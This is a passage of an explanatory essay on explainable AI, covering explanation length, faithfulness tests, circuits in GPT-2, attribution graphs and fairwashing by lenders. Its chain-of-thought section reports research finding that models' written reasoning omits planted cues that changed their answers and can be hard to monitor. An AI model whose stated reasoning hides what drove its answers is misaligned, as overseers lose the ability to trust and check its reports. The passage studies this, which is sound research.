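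One group saw all nine explanations, and another saw only the three for the outcome the AI considered most likely. A third saw the probabilities without explanations, and a fourth traded without help. The researchers ran the experiment twice, once on a stretch of days when the AI's top prediction was right 75% of the time and once on one when it was right 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three outcomes. Altogether 242 people finished, with 31 to 41 in each group.

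When the AI was accurate, people who saw three explanations earned more than people who saw nine. Those who saw all nine earned slightly less than those who saw none, perhaps because reading the case for every outcome weakened the influence of good advice. When the AI was inaccurate, people who saw all nine earned the most. Those who saw three still earned more than those who saw none, so even one-sided reasons may have helped people notice that the AI was unreliable. Whether a shorter explanation helped therefore depended on how good the advice was, which readers often do not know.

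Fukuchi and Yamada then built X-Selector, a program that chooses the explanations by their likely effect. It contains a model of the user, trained on earlier participants' trades, that predicts how many shares a person will buy or sell after seeing a given set of explanations. With nine explanations there are 512 possible sets, including the empty one. X-Selector tries them all and shows the set for which

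| expected user's trade − AI's preferred trade |

is smallest. To encourage a modest purchase, for instance, it might show a single picture and no text. When the price fell sharply around the sixteenth day, it showed reasons for expecting no change as well as reasons for expecting a fall. The best set for its purpose was therefore sometimes longer than the three explanations for the top prediction.

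When the AI was accurate, X-Selector brought people's trades closer to the AI's, and they earned more overall than the earlier groups, though they trailed the group with three explanations for the first two weeks. When the AI was inaccurate, X-Selector did not bring their trades closer to the AI's, and they earned less than people who had seen everything. Its user model was also rough, with a correlation of only 0.43 between predicted and actual trades. The results are suggestive at best, because the two stretches had 39 and 35 participants and the comparison groups were recruited earlier.

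X-Selector aims to get users to agree with the AI, which helps them only when the AI is right. It could also be used to steer people for someone else's benefit. The experiment measured only earnings and agreement, so it doesn't show whether people liked the shorter explanations or understood the AI better.

### How much an explanation could help

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions people made with AI advice. Guo, Ustun and Hullman think results like this are hard to interpret without knowing how much an explanation could have helped. In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), they measure this potential improvement with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty.

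Their yardstick is an imaginary decision-maker who reasons perfectly and knows how often each piece of evidence goes with each true answer. If she sees the evidence v, she picks the action a with the highest expected score u(a, s), where s is the true state of affairs. Her average result is

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | v ) ],

where the outer average runs over everything she might see. The most that anyone could gain from the evidence in a case, which they write X, is R(X) − R(∅), where R(∅) is the score from always choosing the single best action without looking. Suppose half of a set of hotel reviews are fake. Without reading them she would be right 50% of the time. If the text allows a perfect reasoner to be right 90% of the time, there are 40 percentage points to gain.

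A perfect reasoner who has the whole case would gain nothing from an explanation, because the program computes the explanation from the case and the prediction and adds no new information. If a loan officer with unlimited powers of reasoning had an applicant's file, a letter naming two of the applicant's flags would not help her predict whether the applicant will repay. If explanations help real people, it must be because people do not extract everything from the evidence themselves. A short explanation could then help by pointing them to what they missed.

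Guo and colleagues therefore calculate how well the perfect reasoner would score if she saw only people's unaided decisions, and subtract that score from R(X). The difference is what an explanation could still add to the information in those decisions. They then compare this difference with the explanation's actual effect, which is people's average score with the explanation minus their score without it.

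They applied the method to two published studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. In the other, they judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The table gives the effect of several explanations on accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Ten words that weighed most with the AI | +10 (7 to 13) |
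| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Ten words chosen at random | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | Words supporting the AI's likelier answer | +1 (0 to 2) |
| Book reviews | Words supporting each answer | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| Beer reviews | Words supporting the AI's likelier answer | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Beer reviews | Words supporting each answer | −2 (−3 to −1) |

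People were poor at spotting fake reviews unaided, so explanations had a lot to add. They were already good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and the explanations offered almost no information that wasn't already in their own decisions. Guo and colleagues say this calculation would have predicted the failure before anyone ran the study with explanations. It would not have ruled out the gain that Lai and colleagues found on film reviews, because their selective explanations also drew on what other people considered relevant, and the AI's own explanation does not contain that information.

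Highlighting ten words at random helped nearly as much as highlighting the ten that most influenced the AI, and the two intervals overlap. Both explanations were the same length, so choosing the right words accounted for perhaps only three of the ten points. On book and beer reviews, the shorter explanation did about one point better than the one that covered both answers, which is too little to matter much in practice.

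Guo and colleagues also varied the length of explanations directly. The task was to judge whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments, using an explanation that described between one and five features of the model's internal activity, in order of importance. The decision-maker was itself a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person. One or two features made no difference to its accuracy, but three raised it by two percentage points, four by three and five by four. A perfect reasoner would have gained almost nothing from the fourth and fifth features. The result suggests that a reader who does not use all of the information may still benefit from them, though this is only a hypothesis about human readers.

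### Explanations that people trust and explanations that help

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) shows why giving people more of the explanations they find convincing may not lead to better decisions. In its quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. In one part of the game, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with their confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%.

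The researchers compared the explanations that teams accepted with those that came with correct answers. Teams tended to accept explanations that contained quotations or shared many words with the question. Correct answers tended to come with explanations that showed an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning, as judged by a language model. The only kind of feature among the best predictors of both acceptance and correctness was whether the explanation rested on evidence in the question. Teams also gave up wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited particular clues.

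Teams in the study failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and they gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. But the researchers did not assign the explanations at random. In the revisions that the researchers coded, teams usually relied on their own knowledge or on whether the two AI systems agreed, and they mentioned an explanation only 4.4% of the time, so better explanations might have changed few of these answers.

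Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on the decisions people made after reading its explanations, without asking whether they liked the explanations. People judged whether a person or an AI system had written a short Reddit post. Each explanation listed two to six hints, such as looking for informal phrases, and never stated a verdict.

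The researchers first collected 21,263 judgments from 2,452 volunteers, who read hints written by three leading language models. Only 51.3% of the judgments were correct. People recognised 61.2% of the human posts and 41.2% of the AI ones, so they called about 60% of posts human whether a person or an AI had written them. The researchers then trained a small program to predict a reader's judgment from the post and the hints. They rewarded a version of the language model Qwen 3.6 for writing hints that the program predicted would lead people to the right answer. A slight penalty for length kept the hints concise.

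A new group of 693 people tested these hints against three alternatives, with each person randomly assigned to one kind. The accuracies below are estimates that allow for differences between people and between posts:

| What the training rewarded | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted correct judgments by people | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Predicted correct judgments by a language model playing a person | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
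| Correct verdicts by the model that wrote the hints | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Hints that a language model judged better | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The last row is the closest the study comes to training on readers' preferences, though the preferences came from a language model judge. Even when an AI system wrote the post, the judge usually preferred hints about human-sounding features, such as informality, and people who read such hints tended to call the post human. In the first round, people identified AI posts 65.3% of the time when the hints focused on AI-like features, such as polished and balanced phrasing, and 37.3% of the time when they focused on human-like ones. These figures come from different posts, so some of the gap may reflect how easy the posts were to identify.

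The experiment shows that the choice of hints can matter when their format stays the same. It does not test whether shorter lists work better, and it had no group without hints, so the gain over reading the post alone is unknown. It also does not show that people learned to recognise AI writing. A hint about typing errors suggests a human author, and readers may simply have accepted that suggestion, in which case the hints indirectly gave them a verdict. The model in the third row was right on 85.7% of test posts, so a reader who copied its verdict would have done far better than anyone did with hints alone.

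## What short explanations leave out about a model

An explanation that misdescribes the model sometimes helps readers make better decisions, and an accurate one may not help at all. Researchers therefore test whether an explanation matches the model by deleting parts of the input or network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

### Keeping the named features and removing them

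*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that give reasons for their answers, uses two tests of this kind. The reasons are *rationales*, which are pieces of the input text. If p is the probability that the model gives to its chosen label, the tests measure

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the rationale).

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains that a model's predicted probability should drop only a little when the model sees nothing but a faithful rationale, and a lot when that rationale is removed. Suppose a model gives a film review a 90% chance of being positive. The chance drops to 85% if the model sees only the words "moving" and "superb", and to 40% if it sees everything except those words. The two words do well on both tests, with drops of 5 and 50 points.

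For a yes/no decision, we can check whether the decision stays the same. The table applies both tests to the lender's letters under two versions of its rule. A letter passes both if the applicant is still refused with only the flags it mentions, and approved without them.

| Flags needed for refusal | Applicant's flags | Flags in the letter | Decision with only those flags | Decision without those flags |
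|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Missed payment, debt | Missed payment | Refused | Refused |
| Two | Missed payment, debt | Missed payment | Approved | Approved |
| Two | All three | Missed payment | Approved | Refused |
| Two | All three | Missed payment, debt | Refused | Approved |

If one flag is enough for refusal, the missed payment cited in the letter is sufficient for the refusal but not necessary, because the debt alone would also lead to it. An applicant who relied on this letter would clear the missed payment and be refused again. If refusal requires two flags and she has only these two, the missed payment is necessary but not sufficient.

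The letter in the last row passes both tests, yet it leaves out the lack of collateral, which contributed as much as either of the other flags. An explanation can therefore pass both tests without including every cause.

The tests also don't measure whether a rationale looks sensible. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that researchers judge machine-made rationales against human ones, although human rationales may not score well on these tests. This is because people mark the words that justify a label, while a model may have relied on other words, as Lai and colleagues' film-review model did.

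Scores can also rise without any improvement in the explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tests a procedure that detects whether the model has received a whole text or a fragment, and adjusts the output to raise the score. On one of ERASER's data sets, it raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's task score stayed at 58.2. An honest developer would not do this, but an ordinary model may also behave strangely on fragments because they differ from its training texts. The ERASER paper calls its measures a reasonable start and leaves the measurement of faithfulness to further research.

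### Features that matter only together

Many explanations list the features with the largest individual contributions, so they can miss a cause made up of two features. Suppose a bank scores card payments for fraud. A payment gets 10 points if the card and the shop are from different countries, and 2 points if it happens at night. Half the cards and half the shops are French, the rest are Spanish, half the payments happen at night, and the three features are independent. The average score is 6, and a French card used in a Spanish shop at night scores 12.

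| What we know about the payment | Expected score | Points above average |
|---|---|---|
| French card | 6 | 0 |
| Spanish shop | 6 | 0 |
| Night | 7 | 1 |
| French card and Spanish shop | 11 | 5 |
| All three | 12 | 6 |

A list of the largest single contributions would include the time of day, which accounts for one of the six extra points, but omit the mismatch between card and shop, which accounts for the other five. Shapley values do better, giving 2.5 points each to the card and the shop and 1 to the time, but they don't show that the card and the shop add points only in combination. A customer who reads that her French card added 2.5 points might think the bank distrusts French cards, even though her card would score lower than a Spanish one in a French shop.

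Deleting one feature at a time shows that the card's country and the shop's country both matter, because hiding either one lowers the expected score by 5 points. However, this method fails when features back each other up, as they do for the applicant with all three flags. Testing every group of features would handle both cases, but 30 features form more than a billion groups.

### A circuit and three tests for it

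Tests on the input show which features mattered, but not how the network combined them. Each layer of a language model such as GPT-2 has *attention heads*, which move information from one word's position to another, and a block of artificial neurons that processes the information at each position. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers say produces a particular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents circuits as a way to explain how components interact across layers, which descriptions of individual components cannot do.

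A circuit is also a selected explanation, since it leaves out most of the network. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out three criteria for judging one. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right word is "Mary". Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that John's name appears twice, and others steer attention away from it. The *name movers* then copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output.

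Wang and colleagues measured performance, F, as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The average difference was 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output on similar sentences about three unrelated people. In the table, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and K is any group of components in the circuit.

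| Criterion | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | The circuit kept 87% of the model's performance |
| Completeness | F(C without K) is close to F(M without K) for every K | For the worst K found, the gap was 3.09, or 87% of the original performance |
| Minimality | For each component, there is some K such that removing the component as well as K makes a difference | Each component changed performance by at least 1% of the original |

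A circuit is complete in this sense if it and the model still behave alike after the same parts are removed from both. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with even one flag, an applicant is flagged for both a missed payment and debt, and someone proposes the missed payment as the whole circuit behind her refusal. If we remove the missed payment from both, the circuit is empty and produces an approval, but the lender's rule still produces a refusal because of the debt. The circuit is therefore missing a backup. Minimality also allows for backups. Removing the debt makes no difference while the missed payment is present, but it does once the missed payment is gone, so the debt belongs in the circuit. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause uses the same step to count both lightning and a match as causes of a fire that either could have started alone.

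When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads from GPT-2, performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

"Interpretability in the Wild" includes eight backup heads in its circuit. A smaller circuit without them came within 0.1 of the model's performance, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so a researcher who tested only faithfulness would have preferred the smaller one. But the smaller circuit did much worse than the full one in tests that removed random groups of heads. Both did badly when the tests searched for the most damaging groups to remove, so even the full circuit of 26 heads left out something important.

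The account still helped predict mistakes. If the model finds the right name by looking for the one that appears only once, a second mention of Mary should lead to more errors. Adding a sentence about Mary having a good day raised the rate at which the model preferred John, the wrong name, from 0.7% to 23.4%.

Later researchers usually test both the circuit and its *complement*, the rest of the model. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuits behind single answers, treats failure of the complement as a sign that the critical information flows through the circuit.

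### What remains of a pruned graph

Anthropic's method also explains one answer at a time, but with smaller units than attention heads. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a second network to imitate the model's neuron blocks. This network uses *features*, units that are usually inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers draw an *attribution graph* for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt and the possible outputs, and its edges show how much one node contributes to another. For a prompt that asks for the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and already supplies the N, the graph shows separate paths from the last three words to the output "DAG".

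Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It adds up each node's influence on the output along every path. If one feature supplies half of another's input, and the second supplies 40% of the output's input, that path adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the first feature's influence. The program keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence, then keeps the edges that carry about 98% of the influence in the reduced graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

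They show the effect of different thresholds on the graph for another acronym:

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness here has another meaning, the share of the inputs to important nodes that the graph accounts for. The rest comes from pruned nodes or from computation that the second network did not reproduce.

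All of these figures describe the imitation. On its own, the largest imitation of an 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. The researchers add corrections for each prompt to make the outputs match, but the mechanisms may still differ. When they switched off features in the original model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. The graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but an explanation that keeps 80% of its influence may not keep 80% of the model's real causes.

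The researchers make a second selection by hand, grouping similar features and drawing a simplified diagram of the most interesting ones. They deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour this diagram explains, because it leaves out necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise an addition problem as mathematics.

Some omissions simplify an explanation without misleading readers about what the answer depended on. An explanation of a fire can leave out oxygen, for example, because readers take it for granted. Other omissions hide the cause that mattered. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. Their attribution graph shows that the model answered "B" because of features linked to the "B" in the prompt, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on which parts of the prompt the attention heads attended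 to, which the method holds fixed and doesn't explain.

The graphs also show only active features, but an answer sometimes depends on a feature being inactive. The researchers found features for "can't answer" that stay off when the model recognises a name. Explaining why the model invents facts about someone requires explaining why those features were off, but the graph doesn't show them by default.

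### Networks with smaller circuits

Researchers can train a network to be easier to explain instead of pruning a complicated explanation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and forced most of their connection weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well enough. When the circuits performed equally well, those in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that was equally good at predicting code.

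One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another registers which kind they are. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its kind to the end. Across the tasks, the circuits passed both omission tests. They still worked when the researchers fixed everything else in the model at its average value, and the models did much worse when the researchers removed only the circuit.

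Another circuit measures how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. This suggests that a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The complete sparse model and dense models of similar ability did fail in this way. Even so, the researchers' description of this circuit leaves out a further 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

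*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

The sparse models that yield these small circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a leading model this way. They chose the three circuits they studied closely because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They have begun to link sparse models to existing dense ones, so that changing a concept in the sparse model also changes it in the dense one, but those results are preliminary.

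### Several circuits for one behaviour

A network can have several circuits that fit its behaviour equally well, just as an applicant can have several equally short reasons for her refusal, so it can be misleading to talk about "the circuit" for a task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was 1, which is the same pattern as the mismatched card and shop. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and each had, on average, more than 500 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation.

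A toy network might have more spare capacity than a real one, and networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in GPT-2, using the task with Mary and John. The researchers' program finds one set of connections that can do the task, then searches for another, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. From the model's roughly 32,500 connections, it produced sets of 1,158 and 1,289, with only 96 in common. Each set was right 100% of the time when the researchers switched off everything else. When they removed one set and kept the rest, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names.

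Both sets therefore pass both omission tests. It is strange that the model fails when the first set is removed, because 93% of the second set is still in place. Either the few shared connections are essential, or the rest of the network, when left on, interferes with the second set. The search also rewarded sets whose removal broke the model. Whatever the reason, a model can fail without a particular circuit even if that circuit isn't the only one.

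Chen and colleagues conclude that there may be no essential core. The more circuits they found, the less those circuits had in common. When they ruled out any one connection in a three-connection circuit, they could still find good alternatives.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reached a milder conclusion. They studied a copying task in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model is given a sequence such as A B C D and, later, A B C, and has to predict D. They extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but this does not necessarily mean that the models handle rare words by a separate mechanism. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance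 in every model except the smallest.

The different searches may explain why one study found a stable core and the other did not. Chen and colleagues penalized overlap between circuits, while Makou and colleagues ran the same search repeatedly and looked for what the results had in common. Penalizing overlap is a good way to find alternatives, but it reveals little about which connections the model relies on most. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections that most runs select. They also built small models with two separate mechanisms, and their tests could tell the two apart.

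### What a plot of size against faithfulness can show

Researchers often plot how faithful an explanation is at each size, which shows how much each addition helps. In the acronym graph, going from 27 nodes to 55 raises completeness by 12 points, while going from 137 to 236 adds only four. Such plots also allow a fair comparison of models or methods if everything else about the measurement is the same, which is how Gao and colleagues arrived at their factor of 16.

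The scores are averages, however, so they don't show which applicants are exceptions. Suppose someone tries to guess the lender's decisions from some of the flags, knowing how common the others are. She would be right half the time with no flags, 95.25% of the time with only the debt, 97.5% with the debt and one other flag, and 100% with all three. On a plot, the debt would seem to explain almost everything. But about one applicant in 42 has a missed payment and no collateral but low debt, and the lender refuses all of them. Leaving out the other two flags simplifies the explanation for most applicants, but for these it omits both causes of the refusal.

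The plot also can't show whether a different explanation of the same size would score as well. Chen and colleagues' two circuits would appear as neighbouring points at 100%. A low score may also mean that the search missed a better explanation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a GPT-2 circuit, containing 5% of the connections, that scored 0.07 for faithfulness on the sentences used to find it. A circuit of the same size found from another version of the task scored 0.42 on those sentences.

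The height of the curve depends on how strictly researchers apply the keep-only test. If a circuit includes one of a component's 100 outgoing connections, a strict test keeps that one and a lenient test keeps all 100. Makou and colleagues found that the lenient test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can look both small and faithful under the lenient test because the test restores much of what the explanation left out.

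### Causes missing from written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as *chain of thought*. This text is also a selected explanation, since it cannot list every calculation in the network. Leaving out the rules of grammar, for example, only simplifies the explanation, but the text may also leave out the reason for the answer.

Researchers can test whether an explanation omits a cause by planting one. For example, they might add a remark suggesting a wrong option to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to that option, the remark made a difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023. Suggesting an answer or changing the order of the options influenced the models' answers, but their stated reasoning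 did not reveal this. Someone reading that reasoning would wrongly expect the same answer without the suggestion.

Other tests check whether the reasons a model does give affect its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the written reasoning, with changes such as an added mistake or a paraphrase, and checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, though, for the same reason as the result with GPT-2's name movers. The model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have used the reasoning at first and reached the same answer another way after the edit.

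Training models to reason at length seems to help them report what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested whether models could describe how cues planted in exam-style questions influenced their answers. Three reasoning models did this much more reliably than all the ordinary models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chua and Evans suggest that ordinary models may do worse partly because of reward models, which score a model's responses during training. They caution that their tasks are artificial and test only one aspect of faithfulness.

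A planted cue can reveal only the omissions that researchers thought to look for. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, then yes again, with a different argument, when asked whether B is longer than A. At least one of the arguments is wrong, and something missing from both arguments, such as a tendency to answer yes, may have produced both answers. Reasoning models did better than others on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

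A model can also pass a test for planted cues and still leave out other things a supervisor needs to know. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that treats *monitorability* as a property separate from faithfulness. In that research, some models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because their reasoning omitted key factors, and the results varied sharply between model families.

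## Who chooses the reasons, and what the law requires

Developers who test a model's explanations want to know what is omitted, but a lender writing to a refused applicant may prefer that she not find out.

Suppose the lender's letter names one flag. If it names the missed payment, the applicant seems to be at fault, and she may feel that she has no grounds to complain. If it names the lack of collateral, which she shares with 95% of applicants, the reason sounds like ordinary policy and blames nobody, though she might ask whether the policy is fair to people who rent their homes. The choice also affects what she can contest. If her bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, she is unlikely to find out unless the letter mentions the payment.

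*Strategic selection* is choosing among true explanations for one's own benefit. Everyone the lender refuses has at least two flags, so if it names only one per letter, it can always avoid a particular flag. For example, it can leave collateral out of every letter, even though nearly everyone it refuses has none. If each letter had to name flags that together guaranteed the refusal, the lender would have a choice only for applicants with all three flags, who make up 4.75% of refusals.

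*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that lends mostly to one demographic group without a good reason. A refused applicant might have got the loan if she had belonged to that group or if she had earned twice as much. The bank can tell her only about the income. She then has no reason to suspect discrimination, so she loses the chance to contest it.

Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that explainers can use such choices to discourage people from questioning a decision. A company might cite an acceptable feature, such as a postcode, that stands in for one the law protects. Testing the explanation against the model would not expose this, because the model may really have used the postcode.

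### Explaining a different model

A company can go further and explain its model through a *surrogate*, a simpler model, such as a short list of if-then rules, that imitates it. The surrogate's *fidelity* is the share of cases in which the two agree. *Fairwashing* (2019), by Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues, shows how a company could find a surrogate that makes an unfair model look fair. Their program, LaundryML, searches many possible rule lists for ones that have high fidelity but treat people more fairly than the model does. The company can present such a list as an explanation of the whole model or use it to explain one person's decision. Experiments on real data sets showed that this was feasible.

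A small loss of fidelity can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 50 people in one group and 10 of 50 in another, so the refusal rates are 60% and 20%, a gap of 40 percentage points. A surrogate with 90% fidelity may disagree with the model about ten of the 100 people. If it approves ten people in the first group whom the model refused, its refusal rate for that group is 40%, and the gap is halved. With 80% fidelity, the gap could disappear. These are the most favourable cases for the company, since a short list of rules might not be able to single out exactly the right people.

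Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) studied this trade-off between fidelity and unfairness in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*. They found that a surrogate built to explain a model's decisions about one group (the "suing group") could also justify its later decisions about others. A surrogate built for one model could also justify a second model's decisions without using that model's predictions. Both findings suggest that fairwashing will be hard to detect.

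Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring this risk by calculating how much unfairness can vary among high-fidelity surrogates. In the example, surrogates with at least 90% fidelity could show any gap from 20 to 60 points, so a regulator should not conclude from a surrogate's 20-point gap that the model's gap is also 20 points. But this calculation requires the model's decisions about many people, which a refused applicant does not have.

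### Picking the method that gives the right answer

A company has less need for a program like LaundryML if ordinary explanation methods already give different answers. For the applicant with three flags, Anchors should select the debt, while Shapley values can rank either the missed payment or the lack of collateral first, depending on the comparison group. The lender can get the letter it wants, with every calculation correct, by choosing the method or the comparison group.

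Krishna and colleagues called disagreement between explanation methods the *disagreement problem*. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), they reported that 84% of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered it in day-to-day work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes their concern that when methods disagree, practitioners have little evidence for deciding which explanation to trust, if any.

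Methods disagree partly because they make different assumptions. To measure how much part of a picture matters, a program has to replace that part with something. If it uses plain grey, parts that were already grey seem to have no effect. If it uses a blurred copy, which keeps the colours but loses the texture, only fine texture seems to matter. Methods also differ in which altered inputs they give the most weight. Mittelstadt and colleagues hold that none of these choices is better than the others in advance.

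*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them, with developers controlling the amount of disagreement. This would leave a company with fewer explanations to choose from. However, methods can agree on a wrong explanation, or all rank an important cause last.

### What a principal reason takes for granted

Lenders in the United States have long had to tell refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan group these reasons with counterfactual explanations, because both highlight certain features and leave the rest of the model undisclosed. Such explanations work for a model of any complexity and let the company keep the model secret. But Barocas and colleagues argue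 that they are useful only under assumptions that people easily overlook.

One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. The refused applicant can pay off debts, but she can only wait for a missed payment to stop counting as recent.

Another is that the training data are enough to put different features on a common scale. Suppose debts typically vary by £5,000 and time in a job by five years. A program that scales each feature by its usual variation treats paying off £5,000 and staying in a job another five years as equally large changes, although she might pay off the money in a few months.

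The explanations also assume that a feature matters only to this decision. A person who sells her car to clear her debts, for example, might lose the job she drives to.

Finally, the model has to be stable, respond to each feature in one direction only, and have only two outcomes. If the lender starts refusing people with even one flag while she is saving, it may refuse her again after she has followed the advice in its letter. Some models might treat a person with no borrowing history as a risk, so clearing every debt would reduce the chance of approval. A lender might also approve her at an interest rate she cannot afford.

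Whoever writes the explanation settles these matters for the applicant, and Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan object that this gives decision makers unchecked power. They also see a paradox. To suggest changes that suit the applicant, the lender would have to learn a good deal about her life or guess what she wants, and either would intrude on the autonomy the explanation was trying to respect.

They describe another tension, between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden. If the lender gave the applicant with three flags a full list of her minimal changes, she could work out the lender's rule from it.

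### Testing the remedies

One reply is that explainers should disclose how they select reasons, but disclosing the rule is not enough. If the lender announces that each letter will name the rarest flag the applicant has, it can no longer tailor its choice to the person, and anyone with enough letters can check that it follows the rule. But no letter will mention the lack of collateral, because everyone the lender refuses has another, rarer flag. A lender could adopt the rule for that reason. To show this effect, the lender would also have to publish the rule's results, such as how often each flag contributed to a refusal and how often a letter named it. For the lack of collateral, those figures would be 99.75% and zero.

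Offering several explanations gives the applicant some of the choice. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) argues that a varied set will often be more informative than the single closest counterfactual. It also suggests combining related changes, such as a new career and a higher income, to make the result realistic. For the applicant with three flags, three counterfactuals would cover every minimal change, and she could pick the easiest. With dozens of features, though, the company again decides which explanations to include. The biased bank could truthfully suggest a higher income, a smaller loan or a longer employment record without mentioning the demographic group.

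Running several programs may also give the applicant explanations that cite different features but are all of the same type. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several types of counterfactual explanation, some based on necessary reasons and others on sufficient ones, and finds that nearly all existing programs produce the same type.

Follow-up questions let the applicant choose what to ask about, but she has to know which questions to ask. If she asks about her flags one at a time, she will always be told, truthfully, that the lender would still have refused her, and she might conclude that none of them mattered. To learn that they did, she has to ask about two at once. With 30 yes/no features, there are 30 questions about single changes and 435 about pairs. She also cannot ask about a feature she has never heard of.

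Mittelstadt and colleagues want such conversations to cover both what caused a decision and whether it was justified. When an explanation comes from an approximate model, they also want people to learn where the approximation holds and why the explainer chose that range. The applicant would be able to ask much more useful questions if they started with a list of the features and a description of how they combine. For this lender, the list and description make up the whole rule, which is short enough to put in the letter.

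All three remedies still depend on honest answers. An applicant cannot tell whether an answer describes the lender's model or a surrogate that makes the model look better than it is, so someone with access to the model has to check.

### The United States: specific and principal reasons

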